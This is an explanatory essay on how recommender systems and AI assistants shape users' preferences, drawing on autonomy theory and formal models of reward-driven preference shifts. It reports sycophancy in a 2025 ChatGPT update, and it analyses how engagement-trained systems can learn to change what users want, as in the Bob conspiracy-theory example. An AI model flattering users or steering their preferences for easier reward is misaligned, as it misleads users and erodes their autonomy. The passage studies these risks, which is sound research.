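# How AI systems that shape people's preferences and practices affect individual and collective autonomy

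## What does it mean for an AI system to shape what people want and do?

An AI system shapes what people want and do when the material it selects, ranks or writes for them changes their later choices. Two kinds of system matter most here. A recommender system selects and ranks what a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. An AI assistant is a conversational system, built on a language model, that answers questions, gives advice, drafts text and acts on a user's behalf.

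Every day, Ana, an invented office worker, uses a streaming service that queues her music, a social platform that orders her news, and an assistant that drafts most of her messages. After a year, her habits have changed. She plays less folk music because the service seldom queues any. She has bought a stronger lock because her feed carried so many burglary stories that she now thinks burglary is common in her town. She now loves ambient music, which used to bore her. She also sends long, courteous messages instead of two lines, because her colleagues, who also use assistants, all write at length now and she expects them to find a short reply rude.

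The software has changed Ana's options, her beliefs, her preferences and her expectations about other people, in that order. Someone who saw only her behaviour could not tell these changes apart, but they are reversed in different ways. If the service put folk music back in the queue, she would play it again. Police figures might persuade her that the lock was unnecessary. Neither remedy would change her liking for ambient music, which is a preference shift in the strict sense because she wants something different given the same options and facts as before. Her expectations about her colleagues are also beliefs, but they need separate treatment because they tie her conduct to everyone else's. Her colleagues may be writing long messages for the same reason she is, and conventions can persist this way even when few people like them.

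In practice, a change in what people want often changes what they do, and vice versa. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe how people do what they like and also come to like what they do. Ana may have come to like ambient music after first playing it only because it came next in the queue. Researchers also use the word "preference" loosely. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that it is stretched to cover beliefs and moods, so a claim that an algorithm changed people's preferences may be about what they knew or how they felt.

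### How the software works

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual way to build a recommender system. Engineers train a model on many users' logged clicks, purchases and viewing times until it can estimate how likely a given user is to engage with a given item in a given context. The system then shows the items with the highest scores. Since a platform may hold millions of items, a fast first stage cuts them to a few hundred candidates and a second stage ranks those. In the ranking code published by the social network X (2026), a model predicts the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, lingering on a post and blocking its author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Likes and reposts raise a post's score, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it. People at the company choose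 what to count, and their choice affects which posts users see. YouTube moved from rewarding clicks to rewarding watch time, and one explanation in *Agentic AI* (2026) is that clicks had favoured misleading titles and thumbnails.

An AI assistant composes its output instead of picking it from a catalogue, and human judgement enters its training more directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains its models. Engineers start with a base model, which has already learned to predict text, and train it further on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In an April 2025 update, the company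 added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days, and judged that this signal had probably contributed to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Both methods reward outputs that people click on or approve of, and neither requires anyone to decide what users ought to want. This leaves open whether such training favours systems that change their users over systems that serve them.

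### What counts as a preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparative evaluation in which a person or group ranks one thing above another. Other people and machines have to find out what that preference is. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. A revealed preference is what the person's choices imply, an idea that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938 to free economics from talk about mental states. An inferred preference is a system's own estimate, which may rest largely on the behaviour of other people who resemble the user. Ana might say that she prefers foreign news but click mostly on celebrity stories, and a system might predict that she likes crime videos before she has watched one.

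All of these can mislead. People shade their answers, and the wording of a question can affect what they say. Choices depend on which options are available. The encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple if there is also an orange, though she likes apples just as much both times. Franklin and colleagues also cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone cannot establish both what an agent prefers and how rationally it pursues those preferences. An observer must assume something about one to learn about the other.

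In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Etienne Brown (2025) illustrates the same difficulty by imagining that he skips one video in a feed and stops on the next for twelve seconds. He finds six explanations, all of which would leave the same twelve seconds in the log. For example, he might enjoy such videos and want more, or he might think them a waste of time and have stopped only because this one caught his eye. He might also have been watching in order to despise it, or his spouse might have started talking to him.

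Platforms would not necessarily do better by simply asking people what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better, on average, through choices than through written statements. Two well-chosen decisions were enough for the agent to match people as well as it did from a statement. This is good evidence against treating self-report as the gold standard. But the experiment measured success by how often the agent matched the person, and people may choose things they wish they didn't want.

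A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin describe someone who enjoys a film but wishes they did not, and someone who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about themselves. Meta-preferences tend to be steadier than the preferences they concern. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch without weakening their wish to be healthy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) places meta-preferences in a larger hierarchy, which rises from passing urges to practical goals, then to longer commitments and abstract values. People also care how they came to have a preference, which Franklin and colleagues treat as a separate matter. A person might be glad to acquire a taste for opera through study but resent the same taste if a hidden technique had produced it.

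Meta-preferences sometimes show in behaviour. Brown reports an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which participants could set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Although they were not paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. A platform that logs only what these participants watch in the moment would not record the preference about their phone use that they showed by setting limits in advance.

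Ashton and Franklin tell welcome shifts in preference from unwelcome ones by whether they fit the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A recommender that got an author who disliked mushrooms, but wanted to like them, to enjoy them would have helped that author. Ashton and Franklin admit that their proposal has a gap, because a system might change the meta-preference first and then satisfy it.

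### Why influence alone is not the complaint

Nobody forms preferences in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists parents, imitation and habit among the causes of preference change, and Brown points out that people choose careers and partners partly on the advice of friends. People have worried for decades that advertising shapes what we want. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production deserves no credit for satisfying wants that it creates. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes this argument and adds that Friedrich Hayek, Galbraith's best-known critic on this point, granted that most wants do not originate with the individual. Hayek denied that this makes them unimportant. In the 1961 reply quoted in the Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect*, he argued that dismissing wants because they are not innate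 would mean dismissing the whole of human culture. A love of novels, for example, is an acquired taste that novelists helped to produce.

Hayek's reply refutes the view that wants must start inside a person to matter. It leaves open whether some ways of acquiring a want are worse than others, which is also the question with AI systems. Software can prompt people to reflect on themselves, as a perceptive friend can. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. She took the recommendations as a reason to reflect and drew her own conclusion. Brown worries that users seldom learn why an item appeared. If the cause had been something as incidental as a user's neighbourhood, a similar inference would have rested on a mistake.

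The common defence of recommenders, that they give people what they prefer, is also insufficient. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) examine it in *Like It or Not* and argue that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation. Ana's case shows one problem with the defence. Ambient music satisfies her current taste, which the service may have helped to create, but it would not have satisfied the taste she had when she signed up. Anyone who defends recommenders this way has to say which taste counts.

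Some vocabulary for the kinds of influence helps at this point. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, treat the exchange as a repeating cycle. The software presents something, the user acts, and the action supplies both a reward for the software and data for its next move. They model the user as someone who picks, from the available actions, the one with the highest expected utility:

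EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the user's estimate of the chance that action a leads to outcome s, U(a, s) is the value the user places on that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Different types of influence affect different parts of the calculation.

- **Coercion** removes actions or attaches conditions to them. A mild example is a promotional video that the user cannot skip, or a service that demands personal data before it lets anyone in.
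- **Deception** leaves the actions alone and misleads the user about what they will bring, as clickbait does.
- **Trading** offers something that benefits both sides: a news site earns its traffic by showing articles that the reader values.
- **Nudging** exploits predictable biases and mental shortcuts without misdescribing the options or changing the financial incentives. A pre-selected default is a nudge, and so is a fitness tracker's reminder, timed to the wearer's habits, of a bedtime the wearer had chosen.

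Burr and colleagues class both trading and nudging as persuasion, and accept that a nudge may help or harm the user. Persuasion can be hard to distinguish from coercion. When German antitrust authorities examined Facebook, the dispute was over whether such a popular company coerces users by requiring them to accept its data terms to join, or merely offers terms they are free to refuse.

In each of these cases, the software influences a particular decision without changing the user's outlook. Burr and colleagues also describe second-order effects, in which long use changes P or U. For example, a reader who sees only one side of a dispute may come to overestimate how many people hold that view, and a player may come to crave a game that rewards them at every turn. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the software may be rewarded for the click alone. A long run of fair trades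 could therefore change what a person wants, so we cannot tell from the classification alone whether that person remains in charge.

The question is which influences leave a person or group self-governing. Individual autonomy means governing one's own life by motives and reasons that count as one's own, though philosophers disagree about what makes them one's own. Collective autonomy means a group's ability to notice, contest and revise the practices its members share. Either can be lost without the other. For example, each of Ana's colleagues might be content with an assistant's help while the office gradually adopts a style of correspondence that none of them chose and no one person can easily reverse.

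### What may be new about AI influence

Parents and advertisers have always shaped people's preferences, so the case for special concern about AI has to rest on some difference between AI and these older influences. Writers on the subject suggest several differences, which need to be tested.

Personalisation is the most familiar way that AI systems shape what people want and do. Software can fit a message to the individual, whereas a billboard shows everyone the same picture. Burr and colleagues cite online studies with 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. These effects concern single purchases, not lasting tastes. The word "personal" can also overstate how individual the result is. Brown explains that most social media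 recommenders use similar users' responses to similar posts, so a recommendation is based on a forecast about a group.

A feed can also register each response and adjust continuously, whereas a newspaper editor learns slowly and roughly what readers like. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this creates a loop in which users' behaviour produces data, the data shape the algorithm, the algorithm determines what users see, and what they see influences their behaviour. Lerman argues that the loop favours quick emotional reactions because they are easier to predict than considered judgements, but offers this as a framework and research agenda and does not test it. Testing it is hard because, as Ashton and Franklin point out, predictions may improve either because the system has learned about its users or because the users have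 changed to fit the predictions.

The number of people who use a recommender could itself change its effects. Billions of people use platforms that recommenders organise, and Lerman expects use at that scale to have effects, such as polarisation or mistaken ideas about what others think, that nobody could foresee from one user's experience. Because this claim is about populations, experiments that treat people one at a time can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

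The last suggestion is that many people now rely on one supplier. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI acknowledged how many people depend on "a single system for guidance". A bad adviser misleads a few clients, and their friends, who have other advisers, may notice. A change to one widely used model reaches all its users within days and may push them in the same direction, which would leave fewer people able to notice the effect. A common source is not new in itself, since national broadcasters and established churches also spoke to whole populations. Evidence is needed on whether a common assistant, in millions of separate and private conversations, makes people more alike or makes the change harder for them to notice.

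## What makes a person's preferences and choices their own?

Theories of personal autonomy attempt to explain when a person's motives are their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* traces part of the value of autonomy to our wish to avoid inner conflict. The theories differ on what self-government requires. Hierarchical theories focus on how a person's desires fit together now, while historical theories focus on how the person came to have them. Reasons-responsive theories focus on whether the person can still recognise and act on good reasons. Option-based theories add the range of choices open to the person, and relational theories add the person's standing among other people.

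Few of the philosophers who developed these theories were thinking about software. Several wanted to explain free will or moral responsibility, and later writers used their conditions to explain autonomy.

### Wanting what one wants to want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as smoke a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some other desire. The meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin discuss are second-order desires. Frankfurt uses the word "will" for whichever desire actually leads the person to act. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. The second-order desires that matter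 to Frankfurt are "second-order volitions", which are desires for a particular desire to lead to action.

In Frankfurt's theory, a motive is a person's own when the person wants to act on it. Frankfurt illustrates this with three imaginary drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The first hates the craving and always fights it without success. He takes the drug against his will, because he wants a different desire to win. The second has no view about which of his desires should win. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton" and puts him in the same class as animals and very young children. The third is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt concludes that this addict takes the drug freely, although he could not have resisted it.

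Frankfurt's requirement is modest. He allows that people may form their second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought, and on any grounds.

It is also unclear why a second-order desire should have any special authority. If a first-order desire needs the approval of a higher-order desire to count as mine, the approving desire would seem to need approval too, since it is also a desire. Frankfurt accepts that this series has no theoretical limit, but argues that a person can end it without being arbitrary by committing decisively to a desire, and so deciding that no further question remains to be asked about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed instead to a person's satisfaction with their motives, meaning the absence of "restlessness or resistance". *Free Agency* (Watson 1975) separates wanting something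 from valuing it, which means judging it good. Watson thinks people act unfreely when their own motives stop them from getting what they value. A judgement that something is good rests on reasons, so it does not need a further desire to back it.

None of these repairs deals with a person whose approval of a desire was produced by someone else. Suppose a manipulator gives a man both a craving and the wish to have it. Frankfurt considers nearly this case in a footnote, where another person has deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He says both of them may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, like two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. This answer is consistent, but many philosophers find it hard to accept. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) gives the standard counterexample, Thomas Hill's case of a wife who willingly puts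 her husband's wishes before her own because her upbringing taught her to. Her desires do not conflict, but the way they are ordered seems wrong.

### How the preference came about

Graff quotes Gerald Dworkin's formula for autonomy, "authenticity plus procedural independence". Desires are authentic when they fit the person's reflective view of them, much as in Frankfurt. Procedural independence means that the person reached this view without influences that undermine reflection, such as hypnosis or deception. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats this as a second reply to the regress. Frankfurt's reply appeals to the structure of a person's will, while Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele appeal to how the person's attitudes were formed.

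In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), Christman proposed a test based on how a desire developed. A desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. The influence must also not have damaged their ability to reflect, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. If a man is content with a craving but would be appalled to learn how he got it, the craving is his own by Frankfurt's test but not by Christman's.

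Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) makes the best-known case for considering how a person acquired their values. Ann is a philosopher who made herself devoted to her work over many years. Her colleague Beth had wider interests until their dean hired brainwashers to implant Ann's values in her overnight. Both women now want the same things and equally approve of wanting them. Mele holds that Ann governs herself in this respect and Beth does not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her own values and fixed the new ones so firmly that she cannot in practice shed them.

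Yet parents also give children values, including religion and manners, that the children never chose or assessed. If a value can be mine only if I was already autonomous when I acquired it, no value can qualify, because the same requirement applies to every earlier value, back to infancy. Historical theorists reply that a value need not have been chosen to be one's own. Christman asks only whether the adult would reject the way the value developed. Mele can say that Beth's brainwashers bypassed capacities that a small child does not yet have and that a decent upbringing helps to build.

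That reply works well for ordinary childhoods, but less well when an influence also shapes the standards by which the person later judges it. Someone who learned early to admire obedience, for example, may well approve of a strict upbringing. Christman's proviso about reflection should exclude the worst of these cases, but which ones it excludes depends largely on what counts as damaged reflection, and people will disagree about that.

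In an earlier survey, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Christman (1988) distinguishes autonomy as the psychological condition of governing oneself from autonomy as a right against attempts to disrupt that condition, such as brainwashing. The difference matters for software because a company might wrong its users by trying to bypass their judgement, even if most of them could still judge for themselves.

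### Responding to good reasons

Susan Wolf challenged the theories of Frankfurt and Watson with the story of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father, and as an adult he sends people to prison or death on a whim. He fully endorses the desires he acts on, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible for his actions, because his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong. *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) develops her own view that free and responsible agents are those who can do the right thing for the right reasons.

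John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza develop a related condition in more detail in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). It concerns the process that produces an action, which might be ordinary deliberation, habit or an implanted urge. The process must be the agent's own, which for them involves the agent coming to accept responsibility for acting on it. It must also respond to reasons. The agent has to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and would have to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Because they require much less for acting on reasons than for recognising them, weak-willed people who see what they should do and often fail to do it can still meet the condition.

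If autonomy depends on responding to good reasons, somebody has to say which reasons are good. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts theories that let an autonomous person hold any values at all with theories that require the capacity to correct one's values by objective standards. A critic may object that the second kind of theory is no longer about autonomy. If people are autonomous only when they can see what is truly worthwhile, then the ideal is to follow the right rule, which philosophers call "orthonomy", and it no longer matters whether the rule is their own. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* accepts much of this objection but argues that it does not undermine such theories, because governing oneself always depends on being able to govern well, just as flying a plane depends on being able to read the instruments.

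Graff shows how to avoid part of the dispute. Bernard Williams holds that a person's reasons are whatever they would want after rational deliberation, while Derek Parfit holds that some things are worth wanting regardless of what a person wants. Both views allow that people can be mistaken about their reasons. Someone with a toothache may think they have good reason to visit a particular dentist, but they don't if the dentist bribed their way through dental school. The requirement to respond to reasons therefore has some force even before anyone settles what is objectively good, though it then does less to explain what is wrong with JoJo.

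### Having enough to choose from

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) considers a whole life instead of a single desire. An autonomous person is "a (part) author of his own life" (quoted in Graff). Raz sets three conditions for autonomy: the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He supports the second condition with two thought experiments. In one, a man lives in a pit with enough food but can make only trivial decisions, such as when to eat and sleep. In the other, a woman shares an island with a beast that constantly hunts her, so every decision she makes has to be about survival. Both may think clearly and endorse each choice they make, but neither has an adequate range of options.

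One might object that the man in the pit lacks freedom or opportunity but is otherwise as autonomous as anyone. Khader (2020) makes a version of this objection in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, asking what we gain by calling opportunities "autonomy" when we already have a word for them. Raz's defenders can reply that being the author of one's life requires adequate options. People value autonomy because it lets them make one kind of life rather than another, and the man can't do that however clearly he thinks.

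Options also matter because they can change what people want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. An adaptive preference is a want that has shrunk in this way to fit what is available. Elster contrasts it with deliberate adjustment, as when an injured runner decides to take up chess and learns to love it. The fox's preference changes without his choosing or noticing it. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the options return, so the fox might want the grapes again if he could reach them.

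Adaptive preferences are a hard case for Frankfurt, since the fox in the sour grapes fable is entirely satisfied. It is also easy to mistake other preferences for adaptive ones. Khader repeats Uma Narayan's example of women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, and their visible purity attracts visitors to it. An outsider might see their attachment to the veil as a stunted preference, but it partly reflects a sound estimate of what they would lose by giving it up. Khader also points out that an option can be the best available even when the range of options is unacceptable.

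### Standing among other people

Theories of autonomy described as "relational" vary greatly in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, which draws on Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), explains that a relational theory may simply deny that autonomous people must be self-sufficient. Almost everyone can accept this. A person may govern their own life while caring deeply for others, and needs other people to develop the ability to do so.

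Some philosophers make the contested claim that certain social conditions are part of autonomy itself, not just aids to achieving it. Khader sets out several versions. Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people must be able to pursue goals that differ from those of anyone with power over them, and must have enough options that nobody can force them to care for others. Stoljar, in later work, holds that they must be able to defy oppressive norms without loss. Maud Gauthier-Chung holds that, for practical purposes, autonomy consists entirely of equal access to opportunities for well-being. In an example of Oshana's, two women have reflected in the same way and chosen to be submissive housewives, but only one lives in a society that would let her leave. The theory allows us to conclude that she is more autonomous than the other woman, although nothing in their minds differs.

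Khader shares the aim of opposing oppression but argues that these theories work against it. People commonly invoke autonomy to explain why others may not overrule a person's decisions about their own life. If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, they have the least of this protection, and the powerful are best placed to take over their decisions. Holroyd had reached a similar conclusion in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, arguing that a theory that makes social relations a necessary condition of autonomy cannot identify whom we should protect from paternalism.

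Khader answers several replies from defenders of relational theories. Oshana says that oppression reduces people's autonomy and that a concept of autonomy merely describes this. Khader responds that we have some choice among reasonable concepts and should consider what happens when governments and aid workers use them. Stoljar says that the theory calls for more opportunities and never for forcing anyone to take them. Khader answers that force is sometimes the easiest way to secure an opportunity, as when compulsory vaccination gives people the opportunity to avoid rubella. Mackenzie divides autonomy into three parts and counts opportunities under self-determination, so a person may lack them and still be fully self-governing. Khader thinks that this helps only if self-governance takes priority when the parts conflict, and that anyone who gives it priority has conceded that it is the core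 of autonomy.

*How Progressive Are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy* defends an amended version of a multidimensional theory against critics including Khader. Still, Khader's argument seems to me stronger against including social conditions in the definition of autonomy than against paying attention to them. She accepts that oppression can make reflection harder, which is consistent with a theory that locates autonomy in reflection.

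### One fitness feed, five tests

Leo, an invented user, jogged on Sundays and followed two running accounts. Over the next year his feed showed him more and more fitness videos because he watched them to the end. It showed them mostly late at night, when he was low and watched longest. He now trains twice a day, weighs his meals and has left his choir. When friends ask, he says fitness is the best thing that ever happened to him, and he would do whatever he could to revive his enthusiasm if it faded.

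Leo's interest is his own by Frankfurt's test. He closely resembles the willing addict, and he would pass the test even if an engineer at the platform had deliberately made him this way. Watson would also ask whether Leo judges the training worthwhile, and Leo does.

For Christman, the answer depends on how Leo would react if he looked at how his interest grew, which he has not yet done. Suppose the platform showed him a log of his viewing, with peaks on the nights when he felt worst. The interest would be his own if the log did not trouble him, but not if he felt used, however much he had enjoyed pursuing it the day before. Even an untroubled reaction would not count if months of comparing himself with strangers had left him unable to consider the matter calmly. Leo is in a better position than Beth because he was awake for every video, thought about some of them and tried the exercises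 for himself. It is therefore hard to argue that the feed bypassed his judgement altogether, and the interest might well count as his own under Mele's test.

For a reasons-responsive theorist, the best test of whether Leo's enthusiasm for running is his own would be how he responds to a stress fracture. If he rests when the doctor tells him to, he can still recognise a reason to stop and act on it, and the origin of his enthusiasm matters less. It would count against the enthusiasm being his own if he found some excuse to dismiss every scan, or if he agreed that he should rest but would run the next morning whatever the stakes.

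Leo seems to meet Raz's condition about options, since the choir would take him back. It is less clear that he meets the condition of independence. That depends on whether showing him the videos when he was low was manipulation, and how to define manipulation is a separate dispute. Leo also now says that he never much cared for singing, which may be an adaptive preference, unlike the desire that grew. If he says so only because music has disappeared from his feed and his evenings, his old liking for it may return when a friend takes him to a concert.

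On the stronger relational theories, Leo's autonomy depends partly on what would happen to him if he stopped. His employer does not care about his weight. Mia, a receptionist, has the same feed and the same enthusiasm, but her manager favours thin staff, so by Stoljar's condition she is less autonomous than Leo. Khader would accept that Mia has worse options, but would not conclude that her account of her own life should count for less than Leo's.

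The theories would largely agree about some versions of Leo's case. If he had seen the log and approved, rested when injured and could give up training without losing much, his case would raise few concerns under any of the five. If he trained compulsively and hated it, it would raise concerns under most of them. The theories disagree when a user is sincerely enthusiastic but cannot see how that enthusiasm developed, a combination that an engaging feed could easily produce.

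These accounts also call for different evidence. A survey of whether users are glad of their interests helps answer Frankfurt's question but leaves most of the others unanswered. Christman's test requires a record of how the feed and the user changed together, which the platform has but the user usually does not. To find out whether people still respond to reasons, researchers would have to follow them until their circumstances changed. I think Frankfurt's test is too weak to show by itself that a recommender has left users' preferences their own, because the recommender may have produced the approval that the test relies on. Christman's test is better suited to the problem but much harder to carry out.

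### How philosophers apply the theories to AI

Some philosophers combine the theories instead of choosing between them. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, count five aspects of full autonomy: the capacity for self-determination, the duties this capacity places on others, respect from other people, self-respect, and the actual exercise of the capacity. They add material, legal, cultural and informational resources as preconditions. They base the right to autonomy on people's potential as well as their developed abilities, because otherwise a child whom others had prevented from becoming autonomous would have no grounds for complaint. For the same reason, they are especially concerned about how digital surroundings affect growing children.

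Their model also addresses an oddity in the common demand that AI should "respect" autonomy. They argue that software is not a moral agent, so it can neither respect nor disrespect anyone. Instead, it is subject to "ought-to-be norms", which describe how a system should be, and the people who design and use the system have the corresponding duties to act. The model works better as a list of questions to ask about a system than as a way of reaching a verdict. Leo might gain self-respect from his training but lose some of his ability to reflect on it, and the list provides no way to weigh the two.

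Carina Prunkl's *Human Autonomy at Risk?* (2024) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs and values are really theirs, and agency concerns whether the person has real options and can act on them. Prunkl observes that online manipulation and lost freedom have received much more attention than adaptive preferences. This gap matters for recommenders, which both choose the options a user sees and predict which ones the user will pick.

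Building on Frankfurt, Brown argues that authenticity has at least two dimensions, which are alignment between what people do and what they reflectively want, and knowledge of what they reflectively want. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint. She has to notice the source of her unhappiness before she can do anything about it. Brown argues that recommenders tend to damage alignment, because clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of what people reflectively want, but that they can also improve self-knowledge, as they did for Ellie House.

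The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who learn about themselves from algorithms give up the job of making up their own minds. Doyle's example is a wristband that estimates its wearer's mood from their tone of voice. It would be strange for the wearer to conclude that they are angry on the basis of the band's reading. Brown replies that this objection applies only to people who defer to the software without thinking, which House did not do.

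Brown illustrates the danger of unexplained recommendations with Farah, an invented woman who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women because the system is responding to her neighbourhood. She infers that she has been behaving like a conservative, and starts to see less of her family to correct a fault that she did not have. Frankfurt's theory cannot capture this mistake, because nothing has frustrated Farah's second-order desires and she acts on them wholeheartedly. Brown acknowledges that giving users more control would not straightforwardly solve the problem. If House had chosen every playlist herself, she might never have come across the ones that made her think.

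AI assistants raise a different question for relational theories because they act for people as well as showing them things. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) starts from the idea that people become who they are through their dealings with others and with their surroundings. An assistant that answers messages and plans the day takes over some of those dealings. A human secretary does this too but brings a separate point of view, whereas the assistant works entirely within the user's own context. The paper is speculative and offers its framework as a starting point for asking about such effects, but it suggests that a user might approve of each of an assistant's actions and still take less part in forming the resulting habits.

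Graff offers the most direct test for recommenders, which sets two conditions for autonomy. A person must be able, often enough, to act on considerations that really do count in favour of the action, and their decisions must, often enough, cohere with their commitments and life plans. Graff focuses on the effect on users rather than on manipulation, which many critics accuse platforms of, because common definitions of manipulation require an intention, and an intention is hard to find in a company or an algorithm.

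Alice, for example, has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Her feed shows her friends at parties until she feels that her own life is dull, then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. A concert may be a perfectly good way to spend an evening, so she might satisfy the first condition. But she has acted on a passing mood rather than on a commitment. A feed can create such a mood or exploit one that was already there. Graff does not think one concert matters much, but it does matter if the same thing happens most evenings and Alice never learns French.

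Graff claims only that platforms put autonomy at risk, and compares this to negligence. An employer who exposes workers to asbestos does wrong even if nobody can show which of them will fall ill. Graff sees a risk because recommenders are trained to get clicks, whether or not users have good reasons for clicking, and have detailed data from which to infer a user's mood. A leaked Facebook document from 2017 stated that the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", though Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. Graff presents such examples as illustrations, not proof of harm, and notes that research on social media and self-esteem is inconclusive. The asbestos comparison therefore makes the argument look stronger than it is, since asbestos is known to cause cancer.

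Leo's case also shows a weakness in the coherence condition. In the first month, his late-night videos may have pulled him away from his plans, as Alice's feed did. After a year, fitness is his plan, and nearly everything he does is consistent with it. Graff rightly allows autonomous people to change their commitments in light of new experience, so by this condition Leo may be more autonomous at the end of the year than in the middle. Avoiding that result requires asking how the new commitment formed, which is Christman's question. Graff recognises that feeds may affect people's life plans and identities as well as how they spend their evenings, but leaves the matter to other work.

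## Why might a system trained to satisfy users change what they want?

Leo's feed showed him more fitness videos because he watched them, and he came to care more about fitness as he watched. He could end up training twice a day without anyone at the platform intending it. When engineers reward a system for satisfying its users over time, it can increase its reward either by getting better at serving the wants people already have or by moving people towards wants that are easier to serve. Unless the reward distinguishes between these, training favours whichever produces more reward.

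In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest two reasons why some wants are easier to serve than others. A platform may have more material for one taste than for another, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Ana's streaming service, for example, might have a small folk catalogue and an almost endless supply of ambient music. It would soon run out of good folk recommendations, but would always have something to play her if she loved ambient music.

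The incentive arises in four steps:

1. Engineers choose something measurable as the reward, such as clicks, viewing time or approving ratings.
2. They train the system to maximise the total reward over a series of interactions, not just the next one.
3. What users see today affects what they want tomorrow, and so affects tomorrow's reward.
4. If some recommendations lose a little reward now but leave users easier to please later, training makes those recommendations more likely.

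A system can learn to change what users want because some sequences of recommendations received more reward than others during training, even if it has no concept of a preference.

### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, the state changes, and a reward function scores the result. The reward function stays the same throughout, so the model has no way to represent a user who changes their mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

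M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- **S** is the set of possible states of the world outside the user.
- **Θ** is the set of "cognitive states" the user might be in. Each one, written θ, covers everything that affects how the user judges an outcome.
- **A** is the set of actions open to the system.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)** is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a user in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
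- **R_θ(s, a, s′)** is the score that a user in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

The system can influence the user through the transition function T, because its action can change the user's cognitive state θ as well as the state s. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods, so a change in θ is not always strictly a change in preferences.

Once θ can change, someone has to decide which θ should do the scoring. One option is to score each step by the user's cognitive state at that moment. Over a horizon of H steps, this gives the real-time objective:

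U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

A system can be trained to score each moment by what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, since a click reflects what the user wants when clicking. The objective also seems fair, because the person living through each moment gets to judge it.

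In their example of what can go wrong, an AI system can at each step either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such material, and at that point he would not want to see it even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first showing scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original outlook.

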